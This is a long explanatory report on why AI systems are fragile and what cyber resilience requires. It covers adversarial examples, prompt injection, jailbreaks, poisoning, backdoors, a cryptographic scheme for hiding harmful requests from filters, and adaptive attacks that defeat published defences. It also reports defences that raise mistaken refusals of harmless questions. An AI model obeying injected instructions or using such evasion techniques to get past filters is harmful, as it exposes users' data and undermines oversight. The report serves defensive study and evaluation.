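# Why AI systems are considered fragile, and what cyber resilience would require

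## What fragility and resilience mean for AI systems

An AI system is fragile if it does well in testing but fails after a small change to its input, such as an invisible edit to a photograph or a sentence hidden in an email. Cyber resilience is a system's ability to keep doing its essential work during attacks and faults, and to recover afterwards. Researchers, government bodies and security companies say that most of the AI in use today is fragile, and that the organisations using it have done too little to limit the damage when it fails. This criticism matters more now that companies connect AI to email, databases and other software where a mistake has consequences.

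Suppose a hospital installs an email assistant that runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The assistant can use tools to open messages, look up appointments and send replies, so it is called an agent. On most days it saves the staff hours. But any stranger can write to it, it has access to patients' details, and nobody can predict exactly how it will handle a message unlike those in its training.

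### The claim and its history

Accounts of AI fragility usually start with image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took networks that could identify the object in a photograph and searched for the smallest change that would make them misidentify it. For an image x, a network f and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest r for which f(x + r) = l, with every pixel staying in its legal range. They found a tiny change that worked for every network and image they tried. In one set of photographs, the network recognised each object correctly before the change and labelled all of them "ostrich" afterwards. The average change was about 0.65% of the full range of brightness. They named such inputs adversarial examples.

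Random noise caused far fewer errors than tailored changes did. When noise made handwritten digits almost unreadable to a person, the network still classified about half of them correctly. Tailored changes roughly a sixteenth the size made it misclassify all of them. Digits altered to fool one network also fooled others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair, and some of the effect carried over to networks trained on separate data. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy concluded in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that even classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts" that determine the right answer. Theorists are still studying the phenomenon, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) suggests.

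Policy writers then took up the concern. *Hacking AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described machine learning as "rife with vulnerabilities". US government advisers agreed in 2021. *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, a chapter of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's final report, said that protecting AI systems had been "an afterthought", with rare exceptions. It added that only three of 28 organisations in a recent survey had the right tools to secure their machine learning. That is a very small sample for a judgement about the whole country, but the chapter's argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

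In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, guessed that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit every machine learning system of the time that did anything non-trivial. They knew of none that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. They conceded that much the same holds for most software, but argued that major operating systems have become hard enough to break into that most attackers fail, whereas exploiting machine learning "is often alarmingly easy". They also doubted that better models alone would fix this, because they had trained an adversary that beat a superhuman Go program in 97% of games. They gave subjective odds of 20% that someone solves the problem before AI transforms the world, 45% that it happens afterward and 35% that it never does. These estimates date from early 2023, when models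 were far weaker than today's.

More recent statements are no milder. In December 2025, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that nobody may ever fully stop attackers from inserting instructions into the text a language model reads. In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, the mathematicians Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin describe "a fundamental lack of robustness" across the field. Researchers at the security firm Zscaler wrote in a threat report, covered by CIO Dive, that corporate AI systems "break almost immediately" under adversarial testing. Zscaler sells protection against such attacks, so it may be overstating how quickly the systems fail.

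Some researchers dispute the claim, or at least want it narrowed. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks meant to hide objects from the US military's AI. They judged many of them infeasible in practice because the attacker would need too much inside knowledge or an unrealistic way of delivering the attack. Older methods that don't use machine learning could work as well or better. This is a good objection, but it applies less to the hospital, where an attacker can deliver an attack by email.

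### Three claims in one

"AI is fragile" runs together three claims, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

AI systems are fragile in the most familiar sense if attackers with modest skill and money can make them do the wrong thing. Laboratory attacks and public contests provide evidence about this, and a result is stronger evidence when the attacker needed less time, knowledge and access.

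A separate claim is that AI systems fail erratically even when nobody is attacking them. The hospital's assistant might book the right clinic on Monday and the wrong one on Tuesday, from two messages that a clerk would treat alike. Evidence about attacks cannot settle this claim, because a system's performance under random disturbance can differ greatly from its performance under attack. In the 2013 digit experiment, the networks coped fairly well with random noise but not at all with tailored changes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard catalogue of attacks, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explicitly leaves out failures such as plain inaccuracy. Measuring those failures requires separate tests that run systems many times in ordinary use.

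The remaining claim is that organisations install AI with too few safeguards to contain a failure, and that developers struggle to repair the cause. This claim is only partly about models, since it also concerns hospitals and vendors. *Securing Intelligence*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), lists deployment that outpaces security controls among the threats to AI adoption. The campaign group ARI (2026) adds that a handful of companies build the foundation models everyone else uses, so one flaw can spread to all the products built on them. This argument supports ARI's campaign for the US president to designate AI a critical infrastructure sector. Reporting a flaw can be awkward too. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) covers a list of 264 vendors and their rules for accepting reports of security problems from outsiders. Those rules seldom cover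 jailbreaks (27%), which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, or hallucinations (17%), which are confident falsehoods.

There is no settled way to measure the fragility or resilience of AI systems. The agenda for the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026), a meeting planned for April at the request of the US National Science Foundation, included how to measure AI security and which research to prioritize.

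### Why a trained model differs from ordinary software

Developers don't specify a neural network's behavior line by line, as a programmer does for a payroll system. They choose a structure and a large set of examples, and a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit the examples. No person designed the resulting computation, and Szegedy and colleagues were already remarking on how hard it is to interpret. Developers then test the model on further examples, but these are only a sample of the possible inputs, and adversarial examples lie in small pockets that random sampling will hardly ever hit. The hospital's assistant may have no code that forbids forwarding patients' records to strangers, only a plain English instruction not to do so and a trained tendency to follow such instructions.

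A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares this with the old telephone network, which carried its control tones on the same line as callers' voices, so a person with the right whistle could operate the switch. In the 1980s, a new standard prevented this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Database software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types commands into a form that expects a name or an address. Engineers can prevent this by writing the query so that the database never treats what a visitor typed as a command.

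David C argues that such a cure is not possible for language models, because they do not separate instructions from data. They only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train the model to give their own instructions priority. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but they do not create a real separation inside the model. He wants engineers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that outsiders may always be able to trick into using its privileges on their behalf. His history of SQL injection is partly reassuring. Engineers knew of the problem in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults have since made them rare on websites. But the fix for SQL injection removed the underlying cause, which he argues cannot be done for language models.

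AI systems are also harder to repair. Engineers can usually fix a bug in ordinary software by finding the faulty lines, correcting them and sending out an update. A model has no faulty lines to correct. Its developers can retrain it on examples of the attack or put a filter in front of it, but according to CSET's *Securing AI*, such patches often close the hole only partly while costing money or reducing performance. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), written for the think tank RAND, identifies 31 classes of weakness in generative AI systems. Most differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws, and many can be only partly patched. The count doesn't measure how often anyone exploits them. The researchers advise managing some of these weaknesses as permanent features of the system's structure, with monitoring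 and limits around them. Vassilev and colleagues similarly contrast machine learning with cryptography, where designers can often prove a method secure under stated conditions. Developers mostly adopt machine learning defences because they seem to work, and mathematicians have begun to prove limits on some of them.

NIST's *AI Research* page, updated in August 2026, notes that some of the risks of AI systems are common or identical to those of any software. For example, a thief who gets the administrator's password for the server that runs the hospital's assistant can attack it without knowing anything about neural networks.

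### The main kinds of attack

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life at which the attacker acts, and what the attacker wants, controls and knows. Attackers aim to stop a system working, make it give wrong results, extract private information or, if it generates text and images, misuse it. Five kinds of attack come up repeatedly.

Evasion attacks use the adversarial examples described in 2013, which are inputs altered to make a system misclassify them. In a well-known case, an image classifier mistook an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign. At the hospital, a sender might add faint speckles to a scanned referral letter so that the software files it as routine, even though a clerk would read it as urgent.

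In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. A member of staff might get the assistant to explain how to forge a prescription by wrapping the forbidden question in an elaborate story. Prompt injection can look similar, but in its indirect form the user is the victim. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. An outsider could do the same to the hospital by sending an email with a hidden request to forward the last ten test results, without anyone at the hospital doing anything wrong or unusual.

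Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. In 2006, researchers demonstrated it against software that detects computer worms, and in 2008 against spam filters. If the hospital's assistant learns every month from messages that staff mark as junk, an attacker who can add false marks could teach it to discard everything from a particular laboratory. In the backdoor version, the poisoned model behaves normally until a message contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as an odd phrase in the subject line.

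Model theft covers attempts to work out a model's parameters or design. The attacker may need only to send queries and keep the answers. Someone could mail the hospital thousands of invented enquiries, train an imitation on the replies, and then practise other attacks on it in private. This practice can help the attacker because altered inputs that fool one model often fool another.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the kind of attack. In a white-box test, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, which is useful for finding the worst case. In a black-box test, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and uses the system as any customer would. The hospital can learn little from a strong white-box result about the risk from outsiders who can only send it email. RAND's doubts about military systems rest largely on this gap in knowledge.

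### Resilience and its neighbours

The usual definition of resilience predates the current wave of AI agents. NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (2021), a guide for engineers (Special Publication 800-160, volume 2), defines a cyber-resilient system as one that can anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to trouble such as an attack, an overload or a power cut. The guide assumes that the adversary will get past the defences and stay inside for a long time.

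Anticipating, the first of the four goals, means that the hospital's managers work out the worst a hijacked assistant could do and plan for it. Withstanding means keeping essential work going, so that urgent messages still reach a doctor while the assistant is compromised. NIST points out that this work must continue even if nobody has noticed the attack, which matters here because an assistant that is leaking records may go on answering its other mail as usual. Recovering means restoring the service and deciding how far to trust what has been restored. Adapting means changing how the hospital works as threats and technology change, for instance by removing the assistant's ability to send attachments.

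Security, in the narrower sense of prevention, means keeping attackers out. Resilience builds on prevention but doesn't depend on it succeeding. Robustness means behaving correctly when inputs or conditions change, whether by accident or on purpose. A robust assistant would ignore the hidden request to forward test results, while a resilient hospital would keep operating even if the assistant complied. Reliability means behaving consistently and predictably in ordinary use. An assistant could sort mail without error for a year and still be compromised by the first hostile message it receives. NIST observes that engineers who assess reliability typically don't consider deliberate attackers.

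Writers in the field use "robustness" and "resilience" interchangeably. When Bastounis and colleagues write that "resilience is elusive", their evidence is that small changes can flip a classifier's answer, which is a failure of robustness. The distinction matters because NIST's guide treats resilience as a property that emerges from a whole system, including its people and procedures. A hospital that uses a fragile model can therefore still be resilient if it has planned for the model to fail. Twelve of the guide's 14 techniques apply to accidents as well as attacks. The working draft on AI security policy from Educated Guesswork (2026) similarly recommends assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage, whether or not there is an attacker.

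Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, present resilience as the latest stage in a history that runs from the isolated and barely defended machines of the 1970s, through firewalls and intrusion detection, to systems designed with disruption in mind. They consider absolute security neither achievable nor affordable, and propose handing much of the defence to AI agents supervised by people. The claim that AI systems are fragile applies to this proposal too, because a defence built from language models inherits their weaknesses.

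The 2021 definition fits AI least well when it comes to recovery. One strategy NIST lists is returning to an earlier state known to be acceptable. After an ordinary break-in, the hospital can wipe a server and load last week's backup. But a prompt injection leaves the model unchanged, so reloading it brings back the same weakness, and after a poisoning the backup may contain the corruption. The hospital can still restore everything around the model. It can cut off the assistant's access, change the passwords, trace the messages that went out and put clerks back on the inbox.

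## What mathematics proves about attacks and defences

### Why tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples by experiment. The simplest explanation for them needs little more than addition.

Suppose a program sorts a hospital's scanned letters into urgent and routine. It reads 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between −1 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of either 1 or −1, and adds the results to get a score. A score above zero means urgent. An attacker who knows the weights can darken every pixel with weight 1 by 0.01 and brighten every pixel with weight −1 by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.01, so together they lower it by 100. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.01 × √10,000, which is 1.

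Whether a shift of 100 matters depends on the original score. A letter whose pixels matched the weights perfectly would score 10,000 and stay urgent. But if the pixels were unrelated to the weights, most of their contributions would cancel out. The score would then typically be 100 or less, which the attack could reverse.

Much of this carries over to deep networks, which aren't linear but behave almost linearly over a small enough region. The gradient (the slope of the output with respect to each pixel) takes the place of the weights. Bastounis and colleagues point out that anyone with the network's parameters can compute the gradient with little computation. Attackers without the parameters can estimate it by querying the network, or train an imitation and use the imitation's gradient.

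The arithmetic doesn't prove that every deep network has adversarial examples, because the linear approximation may break down before the label changes. Mathematicians have therefore looked for theorems that cover any classifier, and these need assumptions about the data. For example, the data might be points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each labelled by its hemisphere, meaning the sign of its first coordinate. The squares of a point's coordinates sum to 1, so the square of the first averages 1/n. At most a fraction 1/√n of the points can therefore lie further than 1/n^(1/4) from the equator. With 10,000 dimensions, at least 99% of the points are within 0.1 of the equator, so a small push moves them into the other hemisphere.

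This fact about high dimensions explains less than it seems to, because photographs are not scattered evenly over a sphere. Also, a point pushed over the equator really is in the other hemisphere, whereas an altered photograph of a peacock still shows a peacock. More elaborate theorems relax the assumption that the data are evenly spread, but Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains between the rigorous results and practical computation.

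### Accuracy against robustness

Accuracy and robustness can conflict. In an invented example, one feature of a letter indicates the right label 95% of the time, and no small change affects it. Another 10,000 features each lean towards the right label by 0.03, with random noise of about 1. Each is nearly useless alone, but their sum leans by 300 with noise of about 100, so it gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who moves each weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label reverses the lean, and the sum is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The developer can rely on the single strong feature and accept 95% accuracy, or use the weak features for higher accuracy and accept the vulnerability to attack.

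Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in 2019 that for data of roughly this kind, high accuracy makes a classifier vulnerable to small changes. Bastounis and colleagues describe another theorem in which this conflict depends on the network's size. Every accurate network of a given size is vulnerable on certain data, but a larger network can be both accurate and stable on the same data. They also describe cases in which a stable network and an unstable one have almost identical parameters and both have perfect accuracy, so a developer could not tell them apart by test scores alone.

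### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Developers often place a filter in front of a language model to block harmful requests. The filter is usually much smaller than the model, because a large one would add cost and delay to every message. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference in computing power can let harmful requests past the filter.

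Their main theorem applies to any program G that writes innocent prompts with enough variety. For every such G, there are a language model M′ and an attacker's program G′, about as fast as G, whose prompts can make M′ produce harmful output. No filter that runs much faster than M′ can distinguish these prompts from G's innocent ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that anyone can seal quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computing. In the best-known design, the puzzle's maker multiplies two large secret primes to get n, picks a random number r, and uses r^(2^t) mod n as the key. Anyone else has to start with r and square repeatedly, t times, and as far as anyone knows, extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the last. The maker can use the primes to compute the key in a few thousand multiplications, even if t is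 in the billions. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the version published the following year, also assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Both assumptions are standard in cryptography but unproven.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's key and disguises the puzzle and the encrypted text as one random-looking string. A language model uses random numbers to choose its words, so the attacker runs G with this string in place of its random numbers. The result is an ordinary-looking prompt, perhaps a request for a poem, whose exact wording encodes the string. M′ recovers the string from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that could spot such a prompt in less time than it takes to solve the puzzle could also tell the puzzle from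 random noise, which the assumptions rule out.

Ball and colleagues accept that no normal developer would build a model that searches poem requests for hidden puzzles, and write that their constructed models behave in a "contrived and deliberately pathological manner". They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography tend to become real, and cite the theft of over $60 million in 2016 through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once seemed purely theoretical. In the published version, they add that an outside filter with no access to a model's internals has to work for every model, so a single counterexample is enough. This is logically correct, but a hospital needs a filter only for the one model it has bought. There is better, practical evidence that the idea matters. According to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), researchers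 used a simple substitution cipher to get forbidden requests past the filters of several commercial chatbots. Even so, the headline overstates the theorem, which proves that such filters fail for some possible models.

The theorem also applies only to very weak filters. In lecture notes from MIT (2026), the model runs for time t and the filter for t^ε, where ε is a fixed number below 1. If ε is one half, the filter takes a million steps when the model takes a trillion. A filter that always ran for a tenth as long as the model would not count as weak in this sense. Ball and colleagues conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability, but this goes beyond what they have proved. Their input-filter theorem compares running times on a single prompt, so it doesn't show how a company should divide its budget.

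Ball and colleagues also prove that a filter checking the model's answers can miss harm, even if the filter is more powerful than the model. The harm is hidden in an innocent-looking answer until someone outside the system spends the time to unlock it. The proof constructs the measure of harm as well as the model, so it applies only where harm is hard to recognise. A filter can still catch harm that anyone would see at a glance. As an example of harm that is hard to recognise, they describe a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client.

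### Rules that no algorithm can apply perfectly

A filter with unlimited time would avoid the puzzle but still face an older limit. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026), Amer, Kinczel and Long consider a model that could produce any finite string of text. They prove that a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always correctly determine whether an output breaks it. The core of the proof is that a perfect filter would itself be such an algorithm.

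An algorithm can always decide whether an output contains a banned phrase, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it would delete patients' records. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and delete the records only if it finds one. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether such a search will ever end. For policies like this, every filter is wrong about infinitely many outputs, and a filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

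There are two important ways around this limit. If the model's outputs have a maximum length, as they do in practice, only finitely many are forbidden, so a perfect filter exists in principle, though possibly nobody knows how to build it. And a monitor that watches a program run can stop it just before it deletes anything, without predicting the deletion, if the monitor can observe and block every action. This is one argument for restricting what an agent is allowed to do instead of judging what it writes.

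Apostol Vassilev of NIST, who also led the agency's catalogue of attacks, reaches a stronger conclusion in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy a company adopts. He relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which established that any fixed set of rules for proving things about arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. The argument follows Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of the theorem and concerns statements of the form "every program that prints the prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of up to n bits but infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement must be true for some x. A program could search for a proof of such a statement and print the x from the first proof it finds. Its length grows only with the number of digits in n, so for large n it is much shorter than n bits. If it found a proof,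 it would print a prompt that, according to that proof, no program so short can print. The search must therefore fail, which means the statement can't be proved for any x, even where it is true.

The conclusion about evasion doesn't follow from the proof, because the unprovable truth is about how long a program must be to print a prompt, while a filter has to decide whether the prompt breaks the rules. Suppose a policy blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb". It forbids infinitely many prompts, so Vassilev's theorem applies to it, and for some of them, a checker can't prove that no short program prints them. The policy would be a poor one, but a simple word search would still block every prompt it forbids.

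Vassilev also offers a version for real systems, which can read only a limited amount of text. One branch of that proof relies on a statement that is false in that case, so a checker is right not to confirm it. The paper's practical points are sounder and don't depend on Gödel. There are too many possible prompts to test them all, so Vassilev recommends continually searching for new attacks and updating the rules. Language is also ambiguous. A request to show how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief.

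*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) begins its argument with safety training, which usually makes harmful answers less likely without making them impossible. If every answer that had some probability before training still has some afterwards, the total probability of harm stays above zero. This is true almost by definition, and it holds even if the probability falls from one in a hundred to one in a trillion trillion.

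They also propose that any filter limited to a fixed number of queries to the model must let some minimum rate of harm through. As stated, this is false for a filter that refuses every request, since it makes no queries and lets no harm through. The claim needs to be limited to useful filters, and the paper only sketches the proofs. In their measurements, the share of harmful answers from the largest model tested fell from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. They interpret this as levelling off above zero, but the rate was still falling when the tests stopped. They also used keywords rather than human judges to label harm, a limitation they acknowledge.

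### When instructions and data look the same

David C's argument that language models cannot separate instructions from data now has a mathematical counterpart. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) starts from the fact that a model turns each word into the same list of numbers whether it came from the developer or a stranger. The paper then examines how accurately anyone could identify a text's origin from the model's internal state. When trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV measures how much the internal states for the two kinds of text differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A TV of 0.98 would mean a minimum error rate of 1%.

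The formula is standard statistics, and the argument depends mostly on the claim that the two sets overlap. They obviously overlap for single words taken out of context, but Pant and colleagues assume the overlap for states deeper in the network, which also reflect a word's position and surroundings. They list designs to which the theorem doesn't apply, such as separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or an outside program that decides which tools the model may use.

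A more persuasive argument doesn't depend on how the model works. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) consider two situations that look identical to an agent. Suppose the hospital's assistant receives an email saying a patient's doctor has approved releasing some test results. In one case this is true, and in the other the sender is lying. If the assistant can't check, it must release the results with the same probability q in both cases. It then helps the liar with probability q and refuses the honest sender with probability 1 − q. The two error rates add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other.

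A human clerk with the same email and no telephone would do no better. The argument is about missing information, and the remedy is to supply it, for instance with a digital signature or a call to the doctor. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say their theorem doesn't establish how often such indistinguishable pairs arise. They expect the pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision, which seems plausible but is a forecast.

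### A guarantee against small changes

Defenders have theorems too. The best known concerns randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put on a firm footing in 2019. Take any image classifier and make many copies of an image, adding random noise to every pixel of each copy. Classify all the copies and return the most common label. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has probability p above one half, then no change shorter than

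R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius R is about 1.16.

The proof relies on the fact that moving the image moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. With two classes, a given move most easily changes the majority label when the classifier's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move. If 99% of the cloud is on one side, this boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the cloud's centre. Any shorter move leaves more than half of the cloud on that side, so the majority label stays the same. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) explains that with more than two classes the formula is still valid but can underestimate the safe distance,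 because the runner-up's probability can be smaller than 1 − p.

The guarantee can be checked on the letter-sorting program. Noise of 0.5 on each of 10,000 pixels typically moves the score by 50, so a letter that scores 116 keeps its label in 99% of the noisy copies. The attacker's change of 0.01 per pixel has length √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, which is inside the letter's radius of 1.16. It lowers the score to 16, so the letter stays urgent. A letter that scored 80 would have a radius of only 0.8, and the same attack would succeed. The hospital now knows which letters are safe from the attack, although smoothing hasn't made this simple program any stronger.

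In practice, nobody knows p exactly, so the defender estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower bound. The guarantee then holds with high probability rather than certainty. The sampling also takes a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), the original method used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image, and certifying 50,000 images took more than 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time.

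More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides detail and makes the classifier less accurate. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and measures an attack's size as the sum of all the pixel changes. The strongest earlier method in the comparison certified correct labels for 69.8% of images at a radius of 0.5, but only 29.2% at a radius of 3. The paper reports 86.1% and 81.0% for its new method, which treats the network as linear near each image, so its guarantees depend on how accurate that approximation is.

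Even a perfect robustness certificate guarantees only that the model's label won't change when the input changes by no more than the certified radius. That label may be wrong, and a sticker on a stop sign can easily exceed the radius.

### Why the guarantee doesn't carry over to language

Researchers who certify text classifiers need a different measure of distance from the ones used for images, because a word cannot be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses edit distance, the number of deletions, insertions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, and creates its noisy copies by randomly deleting parts of the text.

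Edit distance is a poor guide to meaning. Deleting "not" from "do not forward these results" is a single edit that reverses the correct response, while rephrasing the whole sentence may take a dozen edits and preserve its meaning. Someone who emails the hospital also controls the whole message, so a guarantee against a few altered words offers little protection from prompt injection.

Majority voting is also hard to apply to language models. It needs a short list of possible answers, but two replies to the same email will rarely match word for word. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by sorting replies into categories such as harmful and harmless, but it covers only changes to the image, not the accompanying text. Cost is another obstacle. *CluCERT* (2025) identifies the repeated use of large models as a weakness of earlier methods for text. If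 one run cost a tenth of a cent, certifying a single email with 100,000 runs would cost $100.

### What the proofs leave open

Proofs of this kind show that no product can be a perfect filter for any model and any policy, so a buyer can reject such a claim without running a test. But Amer and colleagues stress that a filter can be wrong about infinitely many outputs and still be wrong very rarely. For any pattern of ordinary use and any error rate above zero, there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks harmless outputs less often than that rate, though the theorem gives no general method for finding it. Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy defined by meaning or effect should state an acceptable error rate and the kinds of use and attacker it assumes, instead of demanding that something never happen.

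The cost of failure depends on quantities that no theorem here provides. Amer and colleagues put the expected loss per use at α × σ × λ or more, where α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ (unrelated to the noise level in smoothing) is the chance that the attack succeeds, and λ is the minimum damage from a successful attack. If one in a thousand emails to the hospital were hostile, one in a hundred of those succeeded, and each success cost at least £50,000, the expected loss would be at least 50p per email. An attacker who can keep rewording a message until it works may push σ close to 1, even if the filter's error rate on ordinary mail stays the same.

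## Laboratory attacks on models and their defences

### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

Researchers use laboratory tests to measure how often attacks get past a particular defence, because theorems don't give that rate. Most run a fixed, published list of attacks against a model, then add the defence and run the same list again. If 34 attacks in 100 succeed without the defence and 10 succeed with it, the defence seems to have removed most of the danger.

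However, the list of attacks was usually written without knowledge of the defence. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows how a system is built, and a defence that fails under that assumption works only if attackers happen not to learn how it is built.

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, compared fixed and adaptive attacks on two small models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tried 300 harmful requests, first from a fixed list and then with a second language model that could reword each request up to ten times. Rewording raised the success rate against undefended Qwen from 34% to 74%. Their strongest defence marks the user's message as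 data, reminds the model of its safety rules and then has the model check its own answer for harm. With this defence, rewording still raised the success rate from 10% to 45% on Qwen and from 4% to 12% on Llama. On a test of harmless questions designed to provoke mistaken refusals, the defence raised the refusal rate from 10% to 20% on Qwen and from 8% to 26% on Llama.

Most of the attacker's gain on Qwen came from trying repeatedly. In a sample of 100 requests, an attacker that read the defended model's replies succeeded on 48, and one that learned only that each attempt had failed succeeded on 41. If an attacker made ten independent attempts against a defence that stops 90% of attacks, at least one would succeed 65% of the time. The measured rate was lower, at 45%, presumably because some requests are much harder to get answered than others.

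A fixed test can also rank defences wrongly. In the fixed test on Llama, attacks succeeded 7% of the time against one simpler defence and 8% against another, but the adaptive attacker beat the first on 31% of requests and the second on 16%. A hospital choosing between them from the published figures could easily have bought the weaker one. Better testing would have taken little computing, since all the adaptive runs together took about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card.

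A successful attack proves that a failure exists. It also puts an upper bound on how well the defence works, because if one attacker succeeds 45% of the time, a more capable one should do at least as well. A failed attack does not show that the defence is secure, since a better attacker may succeed. Neither result shows how often the defence fails in use, which depends on how many people try, what access they have and what they stand to gain.

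### The Attacker Moves Second

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the broadest test of this kind. The 14 researchers, many of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences from four families. Most of the defences had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero.

Prompting defences add text around the input. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. RPO adds a passage automatically optimised to discourage harmful answers.

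Training defences change the model itself by training it further on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers does this against jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign do it against prompt injection.

The researchers also tested four filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

The last group of defences relies on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model doesn't repeat the word. MELON runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same actions again, the instructions probably came from something it read.

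The attacks all repeat the same loop of proposing candidate texts, scoring how close each came to succeeding, and revising the best. In the search version, one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another grades them from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries to the defended system. In the reinforcement learning version, the attacking model is trained on its scores. The researchers also used a method that follows the model's internal gradients, but only against RPO, and they consider such methods unreliable for text. They picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. Separately, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by writing attacks by hand.

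Reinforcement learning beat RPO on 98% of harmful requests and Circuit Breakers on all of them. It also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ. MetaSecAlign had reported that attackers succeeded 2% of the time, but the search raised this to 96%. The attack also got past Data Sentinel by switching the model to a different task, which the model performed with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

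Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack against eight of the defences, including MetaSecAlign, on AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an agent handles email, calendars and bookings while attackers plant text in what it reads. They combined the other seven defences with several models, and the table gives the results for two of those models. "Tasks done" is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

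| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks done | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini: tasks done | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 76% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 75% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 77% | 0% | 75% |
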